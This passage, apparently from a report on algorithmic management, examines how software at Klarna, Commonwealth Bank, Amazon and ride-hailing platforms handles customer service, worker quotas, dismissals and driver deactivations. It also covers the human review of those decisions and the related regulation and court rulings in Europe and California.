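In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had led to "lower quality". He wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human. The interview, published in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), suggests a smaller reversal than many headlines did. Klarna had started a pilot with two remote agents and hoped to add many more. It also still used a few thousand agents from outside contractors, so it had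 never stopped using people for customer service.

Klarna did not pull back the software either. By the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, noted that Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had nevertheless risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. The number of active users grew by 32% over the same period, so spending per user fell by about 10%, from roughly 49 cents to 44 cents a quarter.

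Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the publication that customers complained because they got generic answers and the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. But Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. Members of the public were also angry about what they took to be layoffs. Siemiatkowski replied that the contractors' staff had moved to other work and nobody had lost a job, though Leggett described the change as layoffs.

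No regulator or union forced Klarna to change course. The fear of losing customers probably mattered, since Leggett argued that badly served customers eventually leave and Siemiatkowski talked about the company's brand. But user numbers were growing fast, so there is little sign that many customers were leaving. If complaints did influence Klarna, they led it to promise customers access to a person, while the software kept doing most of its work.

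### Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts

At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the objections came from employees. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). Crozier (2025) explains in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bot triaged incoming calls, so its main power was deciding where to route them.

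The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. Union members said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. These accounts could both be accurate if customers were making over 2,000 more calls a week, since staff would then have more to answer even with the bot's help.

The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, a few days before another hearing, the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. It told Information Age that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and had apologised to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or take redundancy. The union wrote in *WIN* that managers also admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

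Unlike a dissatisfied caller, the employees could see how many calls were coming in, so they could challenge the bank's figures, and their union could bring one case for all 45 of them. But it is hard to say how much the union's pressure achieved by itself, because the bank evidently needed people to answer the phones. The 45 jobs were also less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre positions.

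The dispute was about jobs, not how the bot treated callers, but callers benefited indirectly. A right to speak to a person is of little use if the company has dismissed the people who would answer.

### Who still reaches a person

A company has a financial reason to keep human service for its best customers. Suppose it wrongly refuses $40 refunds, and one in five of the customers affected leaves. If an ordinary customer would have brought in another $100 of profit, the company keeps $40 and loses $20 on average, a gain of $20. If a valued customer would have brought in $3,000, it keeps $40 and loses $600 on average. At the $4 review cost and 5% error rate used earlier, human review saves money for valued customers, even before counting complaints, but not for ordinary ones.

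Phone systems have long been able to recognise a caller from their number or account details and move higher-status customers to the front of the queue. In a podcast interview reported by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski described a future in which AI provides the cheap service "that everyone gets" and human contact is a "VIP experience". But he also said in the interview that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one. ITPro also quotes him making both points.

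His remarks are a forecast and a promise, so they are poor evidence that big spenders already reach people more easily than other customers. Better evidence would come from comparing how long it took customers of one company, who had the same problem but spent different amounts, to reach an employee who could change the outcome.

Some laws would limit such differences by giving every customer access to a person. A European Union directive adopted in 2023 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online. If the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states were due to apply it from June 2026. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader customer-service law that stops large companies and providers of basic services from relying only on automated answering. It gave them a year to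 adapt. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting callers ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States.

The CMA's guidance for British businesses doesn't give customers a right to reach a human. It forbids businesses from making it difficult for customers to exercise their legal rights, which might cover a chatbot that blocks every route to a refund, but a company could comply while using an agent that never transfers anyone. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection law would also be unlikely to help a customer refused a $40 refund, because it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

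Giving customers a right to reach a person leaves the software's authority in place, because the right helps only those who ask, usually after the software has decided. Even customers who reach an employee have no appeal if company policy or the computer system prevents the employee from reversing a refusal.

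## Warehouse workers: automated quotas, warnings and dismissals

In many warehouses, software assigns each worker tasks, times the work and compares the result with a quota. At Amazon, it has also generated warnings and dismissal notices for workers who missed their quotas. Most of the evidence is about Amazon because lawsuits, leaks and regulators have made its internal rules public. Amazon may not be typical of the industry, but its rules are detailed enough to show how a slow week could lead to dismissal and where a person could intervene.

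### How scans become a quota

Warehouses used quotas long before AI. To set an engineered time standard, an industrial engineer splits a job into small steps, such as walking to a shelf, finding an item and scanning it. The engineer adds up the time a trained worker should need for each step and includes an allowance for rest. If the total is 20 seconds per item, the standard is 180 items an hour, and a worker who picks 153 an hour is working at 85% of the standard.

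A handheld scanner shows the worker the next location, and the worker scans the shelf and the item to confirm the pick. In voice picking, a headset reads out the location, and the worker answers with a code printed on the shelf and the number of items taken. Either way, the software assigns the tasks, as call routing does for call-centre agents, and doing the work creates a record of it. In a podcast for Germany's research network, DFN (2023), legal researchers explained that Amazon's scanners record which product goes into which basket or shelf compartment. Software then links each step to the worker's profile.

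The *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens* (2020), a sworn statement by an Amazon human resources director, describes how the company based quotas on the speed of other workers. Before the pandemic, Amazon set the target at a speed that 75% of workers had reached over the previous five weeks. It usually reset the target at least once a quarter, and sometimes weekly in busy periods. Workers in the slowest 5% could be disciplined.

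In a department of 200 people, 50 would miss such a target and ten would risk discipline. If everyone worked 10% faster, the next target would be 10% higher and the same number would be at risk. A worker who kept a steady pace could still drop into the bottom 5% if slower colleagues left.

The second measure is "time off task", which Amazon calculates from pauses in scanning. According to Stephens, a gap of more than five minutes counted towards the day's total. The software excluded scheduled breaks, but a manager had to exempt time spent fixing a problem at a worker's station. The software didn't exclude bathroom trips either, although managers knew not to punish workers for them. Only the worker with the most time off task in each type of job on each shift could face discipline, and only if the total exceeded 30 minutes.

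Amazon's guidance for JFK8, its warehouse on Staten Island in New York, set penalties for time off task. Foxglove's *Busting Amazon's myths about its unsafe warehouses and management by algorithm* (2022), a briefing by a legal non-profit that supports Amazon workers in Britain, quotes the thresholds. The penalty was a final written warning for an hour or more off task in one day, and dismissal for more than two hours. Shorter episodes added up, so by Foxglove's reading three half-hour episodes within a year were enough for dismissal.

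In *The Amazon That Customers Don't See*, a New York Times investigation that SHRM republished, Kantor, Weise and Ashford (2021) reported that the system at JFK8 recorded time off task as the worker's fault by default, unless a manager entered a legitimate excuse. Dayana Santos, whose managers had praised her for months, lost her usual assignment one day when her bus made her late. Her time off task grew while she walked around the warehouse looking for a free station, and Amazon dismissed her that afternoon. When Amazon contested her unemployment benefits, a judge ruled in her favour because the company had given her no earlier warning and had failed to show that she was avoiding work.

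### The Baltimore letter

The best-known evidence about automated dismissal comes from a worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse who complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles disputes over workers' rights to organise. The case appears to match the NLRB docket entry *Amazon, Inc* (2018), for a charge filed on 1 August 2018. Shortly before being dismissed, the worker had complained to human resources about a manager's rudeness and "false accusations" about the worker's speed and time off task. Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, but federal law forbids them to punish employees for acting together over working conditions. The worker argued that this law protected the complaint to human resources.

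An outside lawyer for Amazon replied on 4 September. The NZ Herald quoted her as writing that Amazon's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". The system generated a termination notice when a worker received two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, in a rolling 12-month period. Managers couldn't change the quotas, and could override a notice only if the policy had been misapplied.

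The system had generated three termination notices for this worker. The worker won an appeal against the first, and Amazon retrained them. The second came around Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. The warehouse was busy, so someone decided it was "not a good week to terminate" and let the notice expire. The worker lost the job after the third.

The lawyer supplied a list of people dismissed for the same reason to show that the manager hadn't singled this worker out. Amazon put the number at about 300 between August 2017 and September 2018, according to Lecher's (2019) Verge article, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers* quotes a passage from that article saying the warehouse later had about 2,500 full-time staff. Three hundred dismissals in 13 months is about 277 a year,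 or 11% of that workforce.

This rate is hard to reconcile with a later figure from an Amazon spokeswoman, who told New York Times reporters that speed and time off task accounted for less than 1% of terminations in 2019. About 150% of Amazon's hourly workforce left each year. At a warehouse of 2,500 people, that would be 3,750 departures, and 1% of them would be fewer than 38. Baltimore may have been unusually strict, or Amazon may have counted differently. Dismissals may also have fallen, since Amazon told The Verge that they had declined over the previous two years.

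The Board never ruled on the charge. Nine days after the date of the lawyer's letter, it approved the worker's request to withdraw the charge. The letter became public only when The Verge obtained it in April 2019.

In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon then said that its outside lawyer's letter had wrongly described the system's power and that it was correcting the record with the Board. The company called the idea of automatic dismissal "absolutely not true". It told The Verge that supervisors could override the process.

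### Three accounts of who decides

The lawyer, Amazon's spokespeople and Stephens described similar software with quite different amounts of authority.

| Account | What happens to a worker who falls short | Step of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's letter, 2018, taken literally | The system issues the notice without a supervisor, and the worker can appeal | 3: acts subject to appeal |
| Amazon's public statements, 2019 | The system issues the notice, and a supervisor can override it | 2: sets a default |
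| Stephens, 2020 | The system proposes a warning, and a manager talks to the worker and decides | 1: advises |

Each account helped Amazon. In 2018 it needed to show that a manager with a grudge hadn't caused the dismissal, and in 2019 it faced headlines about robots firing people. Stephens gave her statement in a lawsuit over pandemic conditions at JFK8, where describing discipline as lenient helped Amazon's case. She was under oath, but she described the system almost two years after the letter, so Amazon may have changed it in between.

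The worker's second notice suggests that the letter was exaggerated. The notice lapsed when nobody acted on it, so a person apparently had to carry out each dismissal. That puts dismissals at step 2 rather than step 3. The lapse also shows that managers could be flexible when the warehouse needed staff, although the only ground for an override that the lawyer mentioned was a misapplied policy.

Reviewers are less likely to be overworked here than in a benefits office. The New York Times investigation found that one manager could oversee 50 to 100 workers from a laptop. If 5% of them fell into the bottom group, the manager would have three to five proposed warnings to consider each week, which leaves time for a proper conversation. Stephens said managers "frequently" exempted many of the workers concerned, but she gave no figures. Amazon could settle much of the argument by publishing the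 share of proposed warnings and dismissals that its managers reject.

According to Stephens, a manager could consider any good reason for missing the quota, such as a broken machine or an illness. According to the lawyer, a manager who thought the quota itself was unreasonable could do nothing about it. In both accounts the formula sets the quota, even if a person decides on the punishment.

Automation also gave Amazon a legal defence. A worker who claims retaliation has to link the dismissal to someone who wanted revenge, which is difficult if a formula produced the notice and hundreds of others received the same one. An employer can therefore have a reason to overstate how autonomous its software is. In the earlier cost model, doing so lowers the chance of a successful objection. But a fixed rule might also give workers some protection from a vindictive manager. The call-centre managers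 who searched transcripts for mistakes could choose whom to target, and a formula applied to everyone would make that harder.

In Britain, Amazon's Brian Palmer told a parliamentary committee in November 2022 that "the algorithm is not making those decisions". On this point he was consistent with Stephens, who also said that managers decided, although Foxglove accused him of contradicting her statement. He also claimed that identifying underperformers was not even a secondary purpose of the systems. That is harder to reconcile with software that generates warnings for the slowest 5%, unless British warehouses worked differently.

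### The Canadian ADAPT documents

Internal documents from Canada suggest that Amazon used similar rules outside Baltimore. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes an internal guide to ADAPT, Amazon's system for monitoring productivity and performance. The guide sets expectations at the level that 75% of workers meet or exceed, and makes the bottom 5% eligible for written warnings. After a third and final warning, a case can "progress to termination".

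The 75% rule and the 5% cut-off match what Stephens described in the United States. The number of warnings differs from Baltimore, where dismissal required two final warnings or six warnings in total. PressProgress reported that the software "automatically" identifies workers for dismissal, but that description fits any of the first three steps. It isn't clear from the quoted rules who decides to dismiss a worker after a final warning, and Amazon Canada didn't respond to PressProgress's questions.

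Workers' accounts didn't match the formula very well. One man said he had to scan up to 170 boxes an hour and that targets seemed to vary between warehouses. Another said his trainer told him to try for 300 or 350 items but gave the quota as 400, and that he later heard it was 450. He thought that often only one or two people reached the target. If so, it was much stricter than the official one, which 75% of workers should meet. He may instead have mistaken a supervisor's aspiration for the quota, but workers who don't know their quota can't tell whether a warning is wrong.

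### Dismissed for missing work

Amazon's clearest mistakes involved attendance rather than speed. In spring 2020, leave requests overwhelmed the back office in Costa Rica that handled them. It had a backlog of almost 18,000 cases in early March, and another 13,500 requests arrived in the last week of April. Staff at an office in India had to enter approved leave by hand. If they entered it late, the attendance system treated the worker as absent and sent a notice threatening dismissal for abandoning the job. According to the New York Times investigation, some workers who had applied for leave lost their jobs this way.

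Dan Cavagnaro, who worked at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, took leave and proposed a June return date in a doctor's note, but he couldn't reach anyone to discuss it. The system recorded him as a no-show and sent him notices. In July he lost his job, and his last email went unanswered. Amazon offered him the job back after reporters asked about the case. He had a right to object throughout, but because nobody answered him, the system was effectively at step 4, where it acts with no practical appeal.

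Amazon acknowledged that it had dismissed some workers inadvertently but would not say how many. It said it had hired 500 people to process leave requests and tried hard to contact workers before dismissing them. Current and former staff said that the leave system had had problems for years, and that some workers fought their cases and won while others gave up and quit. The software caused these dismissals by applying a simple attendance rule to records that people had failed to update.

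### European regulators and courts

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated Amazon's French warehouses because of employee complaints and press reports, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The CNIL inspected two sites in November 2019. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly because it considered three measurements from the scanners unlawful. One, called "stow machine gun", flagged items that a worker shelved less than 1.25 seconds apart. Another recorded pauses of more than ten minutes, and the third covered gaps just before and after breaks.

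Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the court found all three measurements lawful. It accepted that the shelving measure was meant to catch errors, not to make people work faster, and that the ten-minute threshold excluded shorter pauses. But the court upheld the finding that Amazon broke the law by keeping every worker's indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed them for so long. Six years after the complaints, Amazon could still use the measurements but faced limits on how long it could store the data.

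In Germany, the data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony, Barbara Thiel, prohibited Amazon's warehouse in Winsen from continuously collecting up-to-the-minute data on the quantity and quality of each employee's work. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the administrative court in Hannover lifted the ban. Thiel maintained in her office's response, *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (LfD Niedersachsen, 2023), that the pressure on workers outweighed Amazon's commercial interests, and she called for clearer legislation. Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon* reported that she had appealed.

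These results are weaker than the Norwegian one, where a regulator's ruling against screen recording forced a call-centre employer back into negotiations. Neither dispute concerned who decides on dismissals. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law already covers dismissal decisions that are solely automated. The German ruling also does not affect a works council's separate power to veto electronic monitoring.

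### California's limits on quotas and automated dismissal

California regulates warehouse quotas and dismissals separately. Since January 2022, its quota law, Assembly Bill 701, has required large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what may happen if they miss them. Employers can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking legally required breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Workers can also request their own work speed data for the previous 90 days.

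The law lets employers choose the quota but requires them to tell workers in writing what it is, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's relative targets. If the slowest 5% face discipline, for example, a worker can't know in advance what pace will be enough. In 2024 the state's labor commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million, saying it had failed to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed this, saying it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues.

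California took longer to limit automated dismissal. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have required human input before an employer disciplined or dismissed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The bill also covered hiring and promotion. The trade publication HR Dive reported that Newsom shared the concern of the bill's author but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools.

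A second version, Senate Bill 947, became law on 30 September 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, described it as the first ban in the United States on dismissals decided by AI alone. The law's requirements apply from 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). An employer can't discipline or dismiss anyone solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on that output, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence. Dismissed workers must receive a notice that explains this and names someone to contact, and they can ask for a description of the data about them.

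Under SB 947, an employer that dismisses a worker without a proper review can face a $500 civil penalty, even if the dismissal was deserved. Suppose a review costs $30 of a manager's time and 5% of dismissals without one are wrong. If the penalty applied only to wrongful dismissals, it would average at most $25 per dismissal, so an employer considering only the penalty would skip the review. Because the penalty can apply to any dismissal without a proper review, skipping the review costs more than it saves once the state catches more than 6% of cases. The state can also order reinstatement, which would usually cost the employer more than the penalty.

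An employer could still have someone sign each dismissal after only a brief look. A reviewer who only confirms that the scanner data are accurate will approve nearly every dismissal for slow work, because the worker was slow by the formula's standard. The new law doesn't address whether the formula is reasonable. Amazon's process as Stephens described it might already comply with much of the law, but the process in the Baltimore letter, taken literally, would be illegal.

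Unions used politics to get what a single worker in Baltimore could not. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labour leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them. SB 947's narrower scope may also have helped, since it avoided some of his objections to the earlier bill. Union contracts can waive the law's requirements if they provide certain protections of their own.

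### Measurable work and high turnover

Warehouse work would be an early candidate for automated management even if the workers had more power. Each scan records that a task is finished and when, so speed is easy to measure. Amazon developed new ways to calculate speed and time off task in the mid-2000s, long before the current generation of AI. The company also had many people to manage. In 2019 it hired more than 770,000 hourly workers, though its total workforce grew by only 150,000, and it hired many of them after a short online screening with no interview.

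When turnover is high, a company loses little by wrongly dismissing someone who would probably have left soon, provided it can find a replacement. Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers each week, which implies an average stay of about eight months if everyone was equally likely to leave. Turnover also reduces workers' power, because someone who expects to leave in a few months has little reason to fight a warning or organise a union. Controlling for turnover would therefore remove part of the effect that the hypothesis predicts.

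Amazon partly chose this turnover. David Niekerk, who built its warehouse human resources operation, told the New York Times that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, didn't want hourly workers to stay for long and saw a large, disgruntled workforce as a threat. Workers' guaranteed pay rises stopped after three years, and the company offered them money to resign. But by 2021, some executives feared running out of people to hire in the United States, which would make wrongly dismissed workers harder to replace.

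During the pandemic, when almost a third of Amazon's 500,000 American workers were staying at home, the company raised pay and offered unlimited unpaid leave. It had already stopped disciplining people for slow work on 18 March 2020, and it had resumed by the end of September. The timing roughly fits the idea that employers are more lenient when workers are scarce. But Stephens said the pause was meant to give workers time for distancing and handwashing, and many at JFK8 didn't learn of it until summer.

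Amazon's own experiments make its productivity warnings harder to explain by efficiency. Paul Stroup, who led data science teams in human resources there, said that one of his teams had tested prodding workers about their productivity and found that the gains weren't worth the anxiety it caused. Team members joked that giving someone $5 would probably work better than a manager's criticism. If the warnings brought Amazon so little, even modest resistance might have been enough to end them, but work on the issue stalled when the pandemic began.

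Comparing countries would be a better test, since the scanners make the work equally measurable everywhere. The NZ Herald reported, without naming a source, that Amazon did not use automatically generated termination notices in Australia, where most employees can challenge an unfair dismissal after a minimum period of employment. Amazon declined to comment. If the report was true, one explanation is stronger legal rights. Another is that Amazon then had only two distribution centres in the country, so automating the notices would have saved little.

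Software may now be choosing much better-paid people for dismissal. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) describes a complaint by 26 employees selected in a round of 8,000 layoffs at Meta. They allege that internal AI systems, rather than managers who knew their work, drew up the list, and that it targeted people who had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, automated selection reached Meta's staff about eight years after the Baltimore letter, which is the order Doctorow would predict. But the complaint also refers to keystroke and activity monitoring, so the delay may just reflect the time it took to make office work as measurable as scanning boxes.

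## Drivers and couriers: suspension and dismissal by app

Ride-hailing and delivery companies such as Uber, Lyft and Deliveroo run platforms, apps that match customers with drivers or couriers. The software assigns jobs, calculates pay, collects customer ratings and looks for signs of fraud. It can also block a worker's account, which the companies call deactivation. A driver can't get work through the app until the company lifts the block, so permanent deactivation amounts to dismissal. Platforms had this software from the start and never gave most drivers a manager, whereas in Amazon's warehouses software took over parts of a job that managers already did.

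### Contractors without managers

Platforms usually treat drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. *Fired by An App* (2023), by the California drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus, says that drivers in the state therefore can't bargain collectively or claim state unemployment benefits, and have little legal protection against discrimination or unsafe work. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* reports a New York city councillor's complaint that no law made a company prove wrongdoing before it deactivated a driver. In the earlier cost model, contractor status makes a successful objection less likely and reduces its cost to the company.

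Contractor status may also discourage companies from hiring managers, because a supervisor who gives drivers orders and reprimands makes them look like employees. A company can instead present an app as a service that drivers choose to use.

The companies fought to keep this arrangement. Uber, Lyft and other platforms led a $224 million campaign for Proposition 22, which California voters passed in November 2020. The measure classed app-based drivers as contractors. The companies were therefore partly responsible for the drivers' weak position, much as Amazon was for its high turnover. In Britain, drivers won a Supreme Court case against Uber in February 2021 and gained the minimum wage and holiday pay, but Social Europe's *UK gig drivers recognised as workers* points out that they still had no protection against unfair dismissal.

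Cost, volume and data explain part of the automation without reference to power. Every order, route, payment and rating passes through the app, and passengers want a car and a price within seconds. Human dispatchers couldn't approve each match that quickly. Dismissals are much rarer and seldom as urgent, so these reasons are a weaker explanation for automating them.

### Job offers and individual pay

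Uber's system for allocating trips, which it calls batched matching, gathers requests and available drivers for a few seconds and then pairs them as a group. Drivers can turn down offers, but only the software decides which offers they see. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted rides that felt unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. It also cites a 2020 Bologna court ruling that Deliveroo's system unlawfully gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

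Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip, so drivers can't check their pay by multiplying time and distance by known rates, as they can under a fixed formula. Some researchers use the term "surveillance pay" for pay that software sets using detailed data on workers. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes an experiment in which California drivers found that Uber and Lyft offered them different amounts for the same work.

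*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, analysed trip records that drivers had obtained from Uber under their legal right to their own data. Average hourly pay, after inflation, had been roughly flat since 2016 and was lower in the year after dynamic pricing began, even though passengers paid more. Pay for earlier trips also no longer predicted pay for similar new ones. The drivers had requested their data with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that takes legal action against platforms, so they may not be typical. Demand and the number of drivers may also have changed during that year.

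A related foundation has brought a class action against Uber in the Netherlands over automated pay and trip allocation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, gives preliminary estimates by the consultancy Oxera that about 67% of drivers in the British data lost an average of £5,337 a year, and 48% of those in the Dutch data lost an average of €7,508. These are the claimant's figures, and they imply that just over half of the drivers in the Dutch data lost nothing.

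California's Proposition 22 sets a minimum for automated pay at 120% of the local minimum wage, but it counts only time spent on a job. At the state's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50, the guarantee is $19.80 an hour. A driver who spends 36 minutes of each hour on jobs is guaranteed only $11.88 for that hour, before expenses. The driver would need to spend 50 minutes of every hour on jobs to be guaranteed the ordinary minimum wage. The software that assigns trips also influences how much the guarantee is worth, because it affects how long drivers wait between jobs.

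### Ratings, fraud flags and deactivation

Customers do much of the evaluation that a supervisor would do in another job. They rate the driver after a trip, and a low average can lead to deactivation. Software also checks for fraud, such as taking needless detours that raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain, gave drivers a "fraud probability score".

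According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of a Dutch case, Uber said its fraud software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour. Two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal rules required them to consider facts besides the software's findings. On this account, the software's role in permanent deactivation for fraud was only advisory.

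Other deactivations had no such check, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which regulates Uber's use of personal data in Europe. For incidents from 2018 to 2022, it found that no person took part when Uber temporarily suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, or permanently deactivated drivers over low ratings (summarised in CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters).

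| Decision | What the software does | Human review before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Chooses who sees the trip | None |
| Pay for a trip | Calculates the amount | None |
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Blocks the account | None, according to the Dutch regulator |
| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Blocks the account | None, according to the regulator; Uber denies this |
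| Permanent deactivation for fraud | Flags the driver | Two employees, according to Uber |

Uber also pointed out in its defense that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number makes the absence of review harder to justify. Spending an hour on each case would have taken one employee just over three weeks. A company would skip such a cheap check only if its mistakes cost it very little, or if nobody there had considered it. Temporary suspensions were presumably much more common, so cost better explains the lack of review for those.

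### What deactivated drivers report

Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. Two-thirds had experienced deactivation, including temporary blocks. Of the deactivated drivers, 30% said the company had given no reason and 42% said it had cited customer complaints. Rideshare driving was the main source of income for 81% of all the drivers surveyed. Of those deactivated, 18% later lost their car and 12% lost their home. Drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer a survey from a group campaigning on the issue, so the two-thirds figure may be too high for drivers in general. Bienasz reported in Entrepreneur that Uber said background-check problems were the most common reason for losing access and described its review process as "human-led".

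In October 2025, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund published a survey of 341 New York drivers whom Uber or Lyft had deactivated. *NYC App-Based Drivers*, by the labour reporter Wishnia, sets out the results and the companies' objections. More than two-thirds of the drivers had received no notice. Of those deactivated by Uber, 74% had a rating of at least 4.8 out of 5 at the time. Of the 154 drivers who appealed to Uber, 95% were still deactivated, as were 98% of the 86 who appealed to Lyft.

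The Independent Drivers Guild, a rival organisation that Uber has partly funded, questioned where the 341 responses came from. It said its own process had reinstated more than 4,000 New York drivers in the previous year, 90% of the cases it opened. Both success rates could be accurate, because a survey of drivers who have lost their accounts will tend to miss those who quickly got them back. The Guild's cases also include many drivers with late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork, who can return once they fix the problem. A passenger's accusation is much harder to disprove without evidence such as dash-cam footage.

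Uber said it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud and safety incidents. Wishnia put this at about 1,500 people if the city has 80,000 active drivers. Neither survey can confirm or refute that figure, because neither drew a random sample from the platforms' own records. *Driven Out By AI*, a survey by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, has the same limitation. It covered 727 drivers across the United States, all deactivated in the previous five years.

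A better measure of error is how often companies later clear the drivers they have blocked. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The clearest evidence about a company's motives comes from Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels in their own cars as contractors. In 2021 Spencer Soper of Bloomberg interviewed 15 Flex drivers, including four who said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them, and several former Amazon managers. An algorithm scored drivers on matters such as late deliveries, and Amazon could dismiss them by automated email. The former managers said Amazon knew the algorithm would make mistakes but had decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying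 people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace. A driver who lost an appeal had to pay $200 to go to arbitration.

Complaints from fifteen drivers chosen by a journalist are weak evidence of how often Amazon made such mistakes, and the company called them anecdotal. But the managers' account closely matches the cost model and suggests that the ease of replacing drivers mattered at least as much as their lack of legal rights.

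### The platforms' reasons for acting quickly

Some complaints, such as a passenger's report of an assault, can't wait for a hearing because every further trip puts someone else at risk, and an app can suspend the driver within seconds. Lyft also argues that complainants shouldn't have to testify against a driver, because this could force victims to relive the crime. Its staff instead contact the complainant and witnesses, read messages and check route data. A different member of the safety team considers any appeal.

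This is a good argument for immediate suspension, but it doesn't justify a slow review afterwards. Suppose a platform suspends 100 drivers after serious complaints, and ten of them are dangerous. If staff review every case within a day, the 90 innocent drivers lose 90 days' income between them and the ten dangerous drivers stay off the road. If the review takes 30 days, the innocent drivers lose 2,700 days' income without making passengers any safer.

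Uber has argued in court that if it explained how it detects fraud, drivers could get around the checks and competitors could copy them. Some secrecy about the exact rules is reasonable, but a driver can't answer an accusation without knowing which trip it concerns. Since June 2025, Uber has notified drivers of complaints through the app, with a short description and usually a date, and let them reply through an online form. It says it leaves out details that might identify the passenger.

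A fixed rule can also be more consistent than a manager with favourites. But ratings and complaints come from passengers, who may be prejudiced, so applying the same threshold to everyone can still be unfair. In the California survey, 69% of drivers of colour had experienced deactivation, compared with 57% of white drivers. The survey can't show how much of this gap resulted from passengers' bias, though half of the drivers who reported racial discrimination by a customer said the customer had then complained about them.

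Lyft told Wishnia that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business. This is plausible when drivers are scarce, but a platform loses little by deactivating one when plenty of others are waiting for trips.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam courts handled the most important cases on automated deactivation because Uber and Ola controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. The claimants were drivers from Britain and one from Portugal, supported by Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union.

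The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only if the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes them necessary, or another law authorises them. Under European guidelines on the article, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and merely confirming the software's output doesn't count as review.

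In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were decisions of this kind. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier court ruling that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22. But the drivers Uber had deactivated lost at this stage, because the court accepted that people had reviewed their cases.

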